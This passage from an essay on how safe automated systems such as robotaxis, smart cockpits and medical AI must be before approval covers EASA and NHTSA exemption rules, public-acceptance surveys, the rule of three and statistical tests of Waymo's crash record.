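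As of 2026, Europe still has its two-pilot requirement. EASA lists a rulemaking task that would eventually allow single-pilot cruise at "at least an equivalent level of safety", but its immediate work is on the "smart cockpit", which Vasile, in *EASA Pauses Single-Pilot Research*, says would handle many of the pilots' functions and monitor their alertness. EASA wants evidence of the technology's value from flights with two pilots before it considers removing one of them.

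This sequence could change the baseline, much as automatic emergency braking does for self-driving cars. One pilot in a smart cockpit might be safer than today's crews but more dangerous than two pilots with the same equipment. EASA's documents refer to today's two-pilot operations, so in that case the single pilot would meet the requirement. But by the time anyone applies, two pilots in a smart cockpit may be standard, and passengers could reasonably ask why they should give up the second pilot's contribution.

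### American exemptions for unusual vehicles

American vehicle law has two levels of permitted safety loss in a single section. New vehicles must meet federal safety standards, many of which assume a human driver and require things like a brake pedal and mirrors. The U.S. Code's *General exemptions*, section 30113 of title 49, lets the transportation secretary exempt vehicles temporarily on any of four grounds:

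| Ground for exemption | Safety required | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance would cause a manufacturer substantial economic hardship | No level named | Makers of up to 10,000 vehicles a year, for 3 years |
| It would help develop or test a new safety feature | At least equal to the level of the standard | 2,500 vehicles a year, for 2 years |
| It would help develop or test a low-emission vehicle | Not unreasonably lowered | 2,500 vehicles a year, for 2 years |
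| Compliance would prevent the sale of an equally safe vehicle | Overall level at least equal to that of vehicles without an exemption | 2,500 vehicles a year, for 2 years |

Every exemption must also be consistent with the public interest and the vehicle-safety law, so even a small manufacturer in financial trouble faces limits on what it can sell.

The ground for equally safe vehicles is a parity rule that allows compensation, much like GAMAB. A car may lack a required part if it is as safe overall as a car that has the part. The low-emission ground is a trade-off rule: Congress accepted some loss of safety to get cleaner vehicles, but did not define how much loss would be unreasonable.

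The cap on the number of exempt vehicles keeps the possible harm small, even if the government cannot say exactly how much loss of safety is reasonable. Suppose a fleet of 2,500 vehicles drives 100 million miles a year. American roads have recently had a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles, so if the exempt vehicles were 10% more dangerous, they would cause roughly one extra death every eight or nine years. With 10 million such vehicles, there would be several hundred extra deaths a year.

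Developers of driverless vehicles can choose between these grounds. According to a notice in the Federal Register, their applications have typically used at least one of the three grounds other than hardship. An electric robotaxi can qualify as a low-emission vehicle, so its developer may be able to avoid the requirement of equal safety. In 2020, the road safety regulator NHTSA used the low-emission ground to exempt Nuro's small electric delivery vehicle, which carried no people.

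Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, took the stricter route. In August 2025 it applied for exemption from parts of eight standards, arguing that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). The vehicle has no brake pedal, for example, because no human is meant to drive it. NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It was the first such exemption for a commercial robotaxi service, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

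When NHTSA considered an exemption for Zoox's robotaxi, it compared the vehicle with conventional ones, asking for instance whether it could stop in the same distance as a car with a brake pedal. It limited itself to this comparison because, as quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces the human driver, and the agency cannot demand better performance when deciding on an exemption. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes the decision as part of a shift towards "demonstrated performance and safety equivalency". That is a fair description for the bodywork and brakes, but Zoox did not have to demonstrate equivalent driving, and NHTSA made no finding that the robotaxi drives at least as safely as a person.

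NHTSA can still limit where and how Zoox operates, and widen those limits as the technology matures. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Carrier Management (2026) that it could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems. Zoox also needs state and local approval before it can charge for rides.

The federal parity test may soon apply to fewer vehicles. In *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* (July 2026), NHTSA said it was updating the standards that assume a human driver, which might make individual exemptions unnecessary. At the time, it was also reviewing an application from another company, Robomart, and funding a three-year project towards the first performance standards for automated driving. If the old standards change before the new ones are ready, a company will be able to sell a car with no brake pedal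 without having to show that it is at least as safe as a conventional one.

### The moral case for a minimum at parity

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard offer one defense of requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the old one. In *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017), they argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars as long as they are no safer than human drivers. They also argue that once the cars pose less risk to other people than human drivers do, driving by hand should be illegal, because the human has become the equivalent of a drunk robot.

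To reach the conclusion about worse cars, one needs something like four premises:

1. Cars endanger people who have not agreed to the risk, such as pedestrians.
2. Nobody may increase that danger merely for convenience or profit.
3. A driverless car that drives worse than people increases it.
4. It makes no moral difference whether the extra danger comes from a machine or from a drunk person.

Sparrow and Howard's wording is slightly stricter than the four premises support. Theirs is the improvement rule, which would forbid selling a car exactly as safe as a human driver. But such a car adds no danger if it replaces human driving mile for mile, so the premises support only parity.

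The premise about consent is true, but it may also rule out ordinary driving, since no pedestrian has agreed to that either. If ordinary driving is acceptable anyway, that is probably because nearly everyone benefits from a society with cars, including people who are currently on foot. Supporters of the trade-off rule can likewise argue that if driverless cars made buses and deliveries much cheaper for everyone, people might all be better off accepting slightly more danger from them. This argument works only if the people in danger share in the benefits, so a company's profits would not be enough.

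The ban on adding danger for convenience or profit does not match how we treat human drivers. A newly qualified 18-year-old is more dangerous than the average driver, yet society lets him drive to the cinema. It also allows large pickup trucks, which are more dangerous to pedestrians than small cars. A defender of parity could answer that novices have to start somewhere and soon improve, but that does not justify allowing the pickup trucks. Perhaps we should be stricter about those too. Even so, existing practice supports the premise less than the example of drunk driving suggests.

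A machine that drives worse than the average driver can still reduce crashes if, like the robotaxi outside the bar, it carries only people who would otherwise have driven drunk. The premise that a worse driver adds danger therefore does not always hold. Sparrow and Howard's conclusion is much more convincing for a car on general sale, because its maker cannot control who uses it or when.

The comparison with drunk driving is weakest when the machine is only slightly worse than people. A driver at the US legal alcohol limit is several times as likely to crash as a sober one. A machine that crashes 3% more often than people is closer to a driver with a mild cold, whom we would not arrest. The comparison is therefore a good argument against deploying machines that are much worse than human drivers, but it does not show that the minimum should be exactly the human level of safety.

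A more practical reason to set the minimum at parity is that organisations replace systems repeatedly, and small losses in safety add up. If each new system is allowed to be 2% more dangerous than the last, ten replacements could increase the danger by about 22%, though no single step looks serious. Medical researchers have the same worry about non-inferiority trials, which tolerate a small loss of performance. A minimum at parity prevents this drift. Comparing every new system with the original would also prevent it, but a regulator would have to keep good records and resist pressure to update the baseline after each loss.

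### Whether parity freezes the level that history produced

The parity rule requires only the current level of safety, which varies enormously between activities. Airliners are extremely safe, partly because regulators and airlines have spent decades learning from crashes. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide. An automated system that makes flying slightly more dangerous therefore fails the rule, while one that leaves roads as deadly as they are now passes. It is hard to see why a death should be acceptable on the road but not in the air merely because road deaths are already common.

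Aviation's rules vary in a similar way. A nine-seat turboprop may fly commercially with one pilot, but a large jet needs at least two. Rutten and colleagues explain that this is partly because a crash of the larger aircraft would kill many more people. That is a good reason for regulators to spend more on preventing one. But an individual passenger's chance of dying matters more to that passenger than how many others are on board, and parity would preserve the difference in safety between the two aircraft indefinitely.

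When the existing level is very high, holding to it can even cost lives. Suppose people fly 100 billion miles a year with 10 deaths, and automation would lower fares but raise deaths over the same distance to 12. If the lower fares persuade people to fly 1 billion miles that they would otherwise have driven, and driving kills 5 people per billion miles, the change prevents about 5 deaths on the road and causes slightly more than 2 in the air. A strict parity rule for aviation would reject it. GAMAB's "globally" would not help either, because it adds up the risks within one transport system. (Single-pilot cruise on an ocean crossing has no such defence, since nobody drives from Paris to New York.)

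Defenders of parity can reply that it is only a minimum, and that manufacturers are free to do better. That is true, but a company has less reason to pay for improvements that the law doesn't require. A better reply is that the baseline can move. Suppose an old metro line has 10 deaths per billion journeys and a new one has 8. If regulators compare the next line with the best equivalent system in service, it can have at most 8, and any further improvement raises the minimum standard for all later lines. If they compare each new line only with the one it replaces, a city with a less safe metro may keep building lines that are no safer.

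Changing the baseline works better for roads than for airliners. Road regulators can choose a stricter baseline, as Britain did with the careful and competent driver, and few people will object. In aviation, fixing the problem might mean accepting a lower baseline, and an authority would have to tell passengers that their flights would become slightly more dangerous because this would save more lives on the motorway. Even if the figures were right, this would be hard to announce, and after the first crash nobody could identify the drivers whose lives had been saved.

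## Arguments for requiring AI to be safer than what it replaces

The improvement rule requires more than parity, but it doesn't specify how much more. A driverless car that had one fewer crash than human drivers in a billion miles would satisfy it. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) notes that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving tied deployment to cars being demonstrably safer than human drivers, but didn't say by how much. Most supporters of the rule seem to want a larger margin, such as 10% or 80% fewer crashes. There are five main arguments for such a margin, though some of them support a different conclusion.

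### Uncertain estimates

If a regulator estimates that a machine crashes as often as people do, and the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, there is an even chance that the machine crashes more often than people. A regulator who requires an estimate well below the human rate will approve such machines less often.

As in the port's crane trials, the amount of data determines how far the machine's recorded crash rate must be below the human rate. If people would have had 100 crashes over the distance the machine has driven, a machine only as safe as people would still have 83 or fewer about one time in 20. One in 20 is a common statistical limit for the risk of such an error, and under it the machine must have about 17% fewer crashes than people before the regulator can conclude that it is no worse. If people would have had 10,000 crashes, the machine can have up to 9,835, which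 is less than 2% fewer.

The margin compensates for missing evidence, so it should shrink as the evidence grows. The parity rule already contains such a margin because it requires proof of parity. Uncertainty therefore justifies requiring strict proof, but not requiring the machine to actually be 17% safer.

More data won't correct every error. For example, a company may test its cars on wide, sunny streets and then send them to a city with ice and trams. A safety margin gives some protection against this, though nobody can calculate the right size for it, and testing the cars in that city through a winter would be better.

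The argument also assumes that approving a bad machine is worse than rejecting a good one, even though people die in crashes that the rejected machine would have prevented. One reason to think so is that deployment can be hard to reverse. A hospital that stops training people to read scans cannot quickly return to human readers. The case for a safety margin is weaker when an operator can withdraw a system overnight.

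### Shared faults

Software failures can cause more harm than the same number of human errors, because one fault can make ten thousand cars misread a junction, while a tired driver misreads it in only one. Suppose a city's drivers have 10 crashes a day, or 3,650 a year. The fleet that replaces them has 5 a day for 364 days, and 1,830 on the day a faulty map update goes out. The yearly total is the same, but the city's ambulances and surgeons can cope with 10 crashes in a day and not with 1,830, so more of the injured die.

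Shared faults also make checking less useful. If two radiologists each miss 1 tumour in 50, and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only 1 in 2,500. In practice they will both miss more than that, because some tumours are faint and hard for anyone to see. Running the same program twice does not catch its mistakes. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues note in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023) that medical software is usually "locked", so it gives the same answer for the same image on day 100 as on day one.

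This danger is serious, but the main remedy should be to limit how far one fault can spread. Requiring a margin on the average crash rate would do little to help. Until the bad update, the fleet in the example looks twice as safe as human drivers, so it would have met even a rule that demanded 40% fewer crashes. If the company had sent the update to 1% of its cars first, it would have had only a couple of dozen crashes that day. Buying software from more than one supplier would help too. Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers who find a fault can repair it in every copy, which no one has been able to do with human drivers.

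### Cheaper service and more use

Cheap robotaxis, like the port's cheaper cranes, would attract more use. When the risk per mile falls by 10% and the number of miles rises by 20%, total harm is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times what it was, an increase of 8%. In general, if use grows by a fraction *g*, the risk per mile has to fall by *g* / (1 + *g*) to keep total harm level:

| Growth in use | Fall in risk per mile that keeps total harm level |
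|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

Here the machine really has to be safer, however good the evidence is. The road-safety aim in Britain's Act reflects the same concern.

It is less clear that anyone should try to stop total harm from rising as use grows. People make extra trips because the trips are worth something to them. Nobody requires carmakers to fit better brakes when petrol gets cheaper, though cheaper petrol also leads to more driving and more crashes. In medicine, the extra use may be the reason to adopt a system. If software has 10% fewer false alarms per scan and lets a hospital scan twice as many people, false alarms rise by 80%, but the hospital also finds cancers in people it would not otherwise have scanned.

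Total risk matters most to people who bear it without getting the extra trips. A pedestrian on a street with 20% more traffic may face 8% more danger and gain nothing. The argument for a safety margin is a good one for these people, but the size of the margin depends on a forecast of demand, which is often inaccurate for new technology. A city could instead limit the number of cars or charge them by the mile.

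### Improvements that cost little

Suppose a fleet of 10,000 driverless cars injures 100 people a year, as many as human drivers would. A better sensor would cost $100 per car per year and prevent 20 of those injuries, so the maker would spend $1 million a year, or $50,000 for each injury prevented. The maker would find it hard to defend leaving the sensor out on the ground that human drivers are no safer.

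Some urban drivers reasoned similarly in six workshops that the British government commissioned on its careful-driver standard. They argued that machines with all-round vision and faster reactions should detect hazards better than people do (Department for Transport, *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, 2026).

This is probably the soundest of the five arguments, but it supports the ALARP principle (reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable) rather than a fixed margin. If the sensor cost $20,000 per car per year, each prevented injury would cost $10 million, and the case for fitting it would be much weaker. The cheap sensor would be worth fitting even if the cars were already ten times as safe as people. A law that required every machine to be 20% safer than people would therefore require too much of some makers and too little of others. But a regulator could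 apply such a law without knowing what each improvement costs. Under ALARP, much of that information has to come from the maker, who has a reason to exaggerate.

### How safe people say machines must be

The last argument is that people will not accept a machine that is only as good as what it replaces. Shariff and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans about ride-sharing. They asked half how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked the other half the same question about a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average.

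The median respondent also believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. Those who rated their own driving higher wanted the car to be safer. Most of them must be overrating themselves, but the demand is sensible for drivers who really are excellent, because they would be less safe in a car that drives only slightly better than average.

In May 2018, two months after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, Shariff and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,925 online participants. The researchers told about half of the participants that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. On average, this group placed their own driving at the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd in the other group. The informed group also demanded less of human taxi drivers, but the researchers detected no such effect for self-driving cars. Overall, participants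 wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%. People hold the machine to a stricter standard, but much of their demand applies to humans too. Passengers get into taxis every day without asking about the driver's record, so the answers may be a poor guide to behaviour.

Surveys in Asia have found even stricter demands. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various rates of traffic harm from either human drivers or self-driving cars. For equal shares of people to accept the risk, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, extended the survey to 549 people in South Korea and found a ratio of 5.5 for deaths. For injuries, the ratio was 4.0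 in South Korea and only 2.4 in China.

The answers about human driving in the same surveys are odd, though, because treating them as binding limits would require Korea and China to ban cars. Half of the Korean respondents would accept no more than about 1 road death a year per 100,000 people, when the actual rate was 8.5. In China, the actual risk was about 90 times what half of the respondents would accept.

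Medical surveys show a similar pattern. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) mailed questionnaires to 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the other adults replied. In one scenario, a nurse assesses patients with chest pain and recognises 84 of 100 emergencies. Physicians wanted an AI system to recognise 95, and the general public wanted all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who do not need a referral, and both groups wanted the AI to refer only 50. Improving both figures at once is hard, because the easiest way to miss fewer emergencies is to refer more people. Arvidsson says in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI could avoid missing any disease by declaring everyone sick.

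At a Copenhagen hospital, a new AI program for knee X-rays made an error on its first patient. Lenskjold and colleagues then asked the radiology staff how many errors they would accept. The 44 people in the analysis, who may have included secretaries, accepted an error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from humans. In earlier tests, the program had been wrong 13% of the time and human readers 10–14%, so the staff wanted AI to make fewer errors than human readers had made.

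People seem to care less about who makes the mistakes when they have to choose between complete options. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* asked people with a disease that damages central vision to rank different ways of having their tests read. The error rate and whether there was a second check mattered far more to them than whether a human or an AI read the tests. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes an American experiment in which people chose between hypothetical medical visits. They were up to 32.5% more likely to pick a visit if it used AI that performed at or above the level of specialists. Questions that ask for a minimum standard may therefore lead people to name an ideal.

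British surveys suggest that a small margin might be enough. The consultancy DG Cities questioned 1,000 people in December 2024, as Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*. Only 3.7% would use a self-driving car slightly less safe than a careful and competent driver. The share rose to 36.8% if the car was equally safe, 56.5% if it was slightly safer and about three in four if it was much safer. DG Cities also asked about support for widespread use of the cars. According to TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems*, support rose from under half to nearly three-quarters if the cars would reduce serious injuries and deaths by just 5%. (The research belonged to a government-funded project to advance the deployment of self-driving cars, as DG Cities' *Is it possible to shift public opinion on automated cars?* explains.)

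In the government's workshops, 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk discussed the careful-driver standard at length. The share who called it a reasonable benchmark for machines rose from 38% beforehand to 73% afterwards, and the share who thought the same standard could apply to people and machines rose from 55% to 89%. Most rejected the average driver as a standard but accepted the careful driver once they understood that this meant someone better than average. The organisers had shown them a chart making this point, which may explain part of the shift, and the sample was small and unrepresentative. Still, many people may accept parity if the baseline is high enough.

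### The charge of a double standard

It can look like prejudice to refuse a machine but accept a person who causes equal harm. One participant in the British workshops said "we give human drivers a certain level of leniency" and thought automated cars should get the same.

A common argument for a stricter standard is that someone must answer for a death. Courts can punish drunk drivers, which deters others from driving drunk, but they cannot punish software. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% of respondents wanted the doctor to be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9% took the opposite view. Making companies legally liable for their machines' crashes would close this gap in accountability directly. Without such liability, a requirement of 20% fewer crashes would still leave the families of the remaining victims with nobody to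 sue.

Another reply is that people give up control when a machine drives. A driver can slow down in fog, but a passenger in a driverless car has to trust the machine. A driver who really is careful therefore has good reason to want a machine that drives at least as well. But this does not explain why Shariff's participants demanded more of a self-driving taxi than of a human taxi driver, since a passenger controls neither. It also doesn't apply to pedestrians, who don't control the car in either case.

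Pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, so the appeal to consent has the same problem as Sparrow and Howard's argument. It works better as a point about reciprocity. Drivers endanger one another and are sometimes pedestrians themselves, so they bear roughly the kind of risk they impose. The owners of a robotaxi company in another city bear none of the risk they impose. That may justify holding the company to a higher safety standard, but less so if most of the people at risk also use its cars.

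These replies give some grounds for treating machines differently, but none of them justifies a specific figure, such as four or five times as safe. The strongest reason for a difference is still that makers can often improve a machine cheaply in ways that are physically impossible for a human driver.

### Whether public demand is itself a reason

Many of the survey questions concern whether people would choose to ride in a self-driving car, which they can decline to do for any reason. The answers are therefore more useful to a company estimating its sales than to a regulator. If only 11% of people would ride in a car that is 10% safer than average, that is no reason to forbid those people from riding in it. Pedestrians cannot opt out of sharing the road with these cars, so their views on which vehicles may use it carry more weight.

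Public fears are also a practical reason to require a safety margin, even when those fears are mistaken. Liu, Wang and Vincent warn that people over-react to crashes involving self-driving cars, so cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers might turn the public against the technology. Shariff and colleagues report physical attacks on such cars after the Uber death. If a backlash kept much safer cars off the road for years, requiring a margin at the start could save lives overall, though how likely this is remains a guess.

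Part of the demand rests on mistakes. In the DG Cities survey, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. People who think the roads are that safe will see less to gain from replacing human drivers. Shariff and colleagues also describe an experiment on *betrayal aversion*, a particular dislike of harm from things meant to protect us. Participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They chose the more dangerous option, unless the harm caused by the vaccine was vastly worse than the harm of going unprotected. A regulator who followed such preferences would let more people be hurt to avoid a kind of harm they especially dislike.

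But distrust may have a better basis. In two experiments, Liu and colleagues told students in China and South Korea that a taxi driver or a self-driving car had the average safety of all human drivers. The students accepted less risk from the machine. Lower trust explained the difference. They also feared the machine more, but fear did not explain it. Perhaps they didn't believe that the machine was as safe as the researchers said. In that case, demanding a machine five times as safe is a way of discounting a doubtful claim, and the argument from public acceptance becomes another version of the argument from uncertainty.

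The British workshops fit this explanation. Participants distrusted information from manufacturers, and when asked which kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits. A regulator could address that distrust with better evidence, without changing the required level of safety. This would not satisfy people who believed the figures and still objected to the machine, and it is unclear from the surveys how many such people there are. Researchers could find out by telling all participants the same crash rate and varying whether the manufacturer or an independent inspector vouched for it.

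## What it takes to show that a system is safe enough

An inspector can't vouch for a crash rate that nobody has measured, and the rate of fatal crashes is hard to measure because they are so rare. American drivers cover nearly 100 million miles for every death, so a test fleet could drive for years without killing anyone and still be several times as dangerous as the average American driver.

### The rule of three

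Suppose the port tries out a new crane for *n* lifts and nobody dies. If each lift has a probability *p* of killing someone, and the lifts are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The port wants to know how high *p* could be before that much luck becomes implausible, so it looks for the value at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

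Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million lifts without a death, the port can be 95% confident that the crane kills no more than 3 people per million lifts, but it cannot rule out a rate of 2 per million at that confidence level.

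*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing for more common harms takes much less driving. People have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars were no worse on that measure.

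A car that is safer than human drivers would often fail the test for deaths, which requires driving 275 million miles without one. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. A car twice as safe would still fail nearly four times in five. The tester could continue after one death, but the car would then need to drive about 435 million miles in total without another.

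Showing that a car is slightly safer than people takes far more driving, because the tester has to tell a small difference from luck. Take a car that causes 20% fewer deaths. Over 5 billion miles, people would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43, a gap of 11. But the car's count also varies by chance, typically by the square root of 43, or about 6.6. For 95% confidence the gap has to be 1.645 times that, which is again 11. After 5 billion miles, the car therefore has only an even chance of passing. To raise the chance to 80%, Kalra and Paddock use the formula

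*miles needed* = *c* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *c*))²

where *h* is the human death rate per mile and *c* is the car's. The answer is 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 518 years. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, a small improvement is very expensive to prove. For a car that is 5% safer, the distance is 215 billion miles.

To prove that a self-driving car causes any given kind of harm 20% less often than human drivers, testers would have to drive it about as far as people drive, on average, before causing 124 such events. That distance is 161 million miles for reported injuries and 11 billion miles for deaths. American drivers together cover 11 billion miles in under a day and a half, so the obstacle is the size of the test fleet. The human death rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013,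 so a test lasting decades would end by comparing the car with an outdated rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove that a driverless car is safe by test-driving it before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many were on the road.

### Waymo's crash record

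By the end of June 2026, ten years after Kalra and Paddock's paper, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about the distance in their first calculation.

The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers the first 56.7 million of those miles, up to January 2025. It found significantly fewer crashes with serious injuries, with any reported injury and with airbag deployments than human drivers would have had. The largest reduction was at junctions, where there were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. The Department for Transport quotes the study as finding 85% fewer serious-injury crashes.

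Waymo has since extended the comparison several times. Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer at 220 million. These are approximate totals from the figures to June 2026:

| Crashes in which | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
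| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Someone reported an injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because a car can do little to keep the driver behind from hitting it.

Critics quoted by Quartz point out that severe crashes are few. But the count is low because Waymo had so few of them over a distance in which people would have had 58. If Waymo's true average over that distance were 9, it would have 3 or fewer only about 2% of the time, and even 9 would be 84% below the human figure. (This takes the figure of 58 as exact, which it isn't.)

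### How Waymo calculates the human figure

Waymo starts from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways, where its cars have driven little.

Waymo then weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. Suppose people in some city have 4 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.75. A robotaxi that does three-quarters of its driving downtown and has 2.5 crashes per million miles would look worse than people, but people would have 3.25 on the same mix of streets.

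Human and robotaxi crash rates must also be counted in the same unit. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi company knows how often its own vehicles crash, so Waymo also counts the human side by vehicle. Using the number of crashes instead would nearly halve the human rate and make the robotaxi look much worse than it is.

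Finally, people do not report every crash. Waymo uses a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. If some of those also go unreported, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

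The comparison with human drivers still has limits. The mileage data are yearly averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although driving is more dangerous late at night. None of its cities gets much snow. The benchmark is the average driver, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so the record does not directly show whether Waymo meets Britain's careful and competent standard. But careful drivers would have to be far safer than average to match Waymo. If they had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, they would have had 29 over this distance, compared with Waymo's 3.

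### What the record says about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries, so no more than about three of the crashes in its total can have been fatal. (It leaves out crashes for which it could not obtain a police report.)

If none of the three crashes was fatal, the rule of three gives a highest plausible rate of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the same as the national death rate. That limit rises to 1.7 if one was fatal and 2.9 if all three were. So even if none was fatal, the record barely shows that Waymo matches the national rate. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes rural highways and motorcycles, and it counts people killed, while Waymo counts vehicles in crashes.

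The evidence could soon become much stronger. If Waymo's cars cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, 600 million miles of driving would give the company a better than four-in-five chance of showing that its cars are safer. At its current rate of about four million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance in early 2028.

Until then, the evidence about deaths is indirect. Fatal and serious crashes have many of the same causes, so a 95% fall in the two combined makes a rise in deaths unlikely. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but it covers only fatal crashes that happened with human drivers, so it cannot reveal a kind that only a machine would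 cause. The safety engineer Koopman complains in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that the industry claims success before it has statistical confidence about deaths. He is right about deaths, but preventing about 55 serious crashes is a considerable benefit in itself.

### Other objections to the record

Koopman also argues that it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi, full of safety equipment, with human-driven cars that include 20-year-old models. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re suggests that the age of the cars explains little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

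Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell just as much as injury crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not there is a passenger, so this suggests that injuries didn't fall only because robotaxis make some trips with nobody inside to be hurt.

A harder problem is that the software keeps changing. The 271.3 million miles were driven by many versions, and Koopman warns that every update, new vehicle or new service area makes past data less predictive. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast. Waymo's own figures allow a better check. Between March and June 2026 it added about 50 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 8 serious crashes. Waymo's total appears to have stayed at 3, which means it had no new ones. By the rule of three, no serious crashes in 50 million miles implies a rate of at most 0.06 per million miles, while the human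 rate is 0.21. Unless missing police reports change the count, one quarter's driving is enough to show that the recent software is much safer than human drivers, but it can't show whether the next update will be.

New cities raise a similar difficulty. Waymo had no serious crashes in its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would still have had none about 15% of the time. The 87% reduction in injury crashes of all kinds in Atlanta is better evidence.

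Other companies also cannot use Waymo's record to show that their own cars are safe, because it covers one service with its own sensors, maps and remote staff who can help the cars on request. Tesla or Zoox would need to show their own figures, which outsiders cannot work out. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American insurers, explains that companies must report crashes to the federal government but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes its mileage. The researchers counted 50 crashes by Cruise's cars that were serious enough to report to the police, but without mileage they could not say whether that was many or few.

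The same institute has produced the best independent check on Waymo. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than people over about 50 million miles, and had 81% fewer injury crashes. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than people did.

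These researchers chose their own method and still found a large improvement, so Waymo's result is unlikely to come from a favorable choice of benchmark. But they relied on Waymo for the mileage and for descriptions of its crashes. Teoh and colleagues also say that reading crash reports one by one will become impossible as fleets grow.

### Why Britain set no numerical target

Some respondents to Britain's consultations wanted the safety standard for self-driving cars to include a number, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or the same safety level as the safest few per cent of drivers. The Department for Transport declined, mainly because nobody knows a new car's crash rate before launch.

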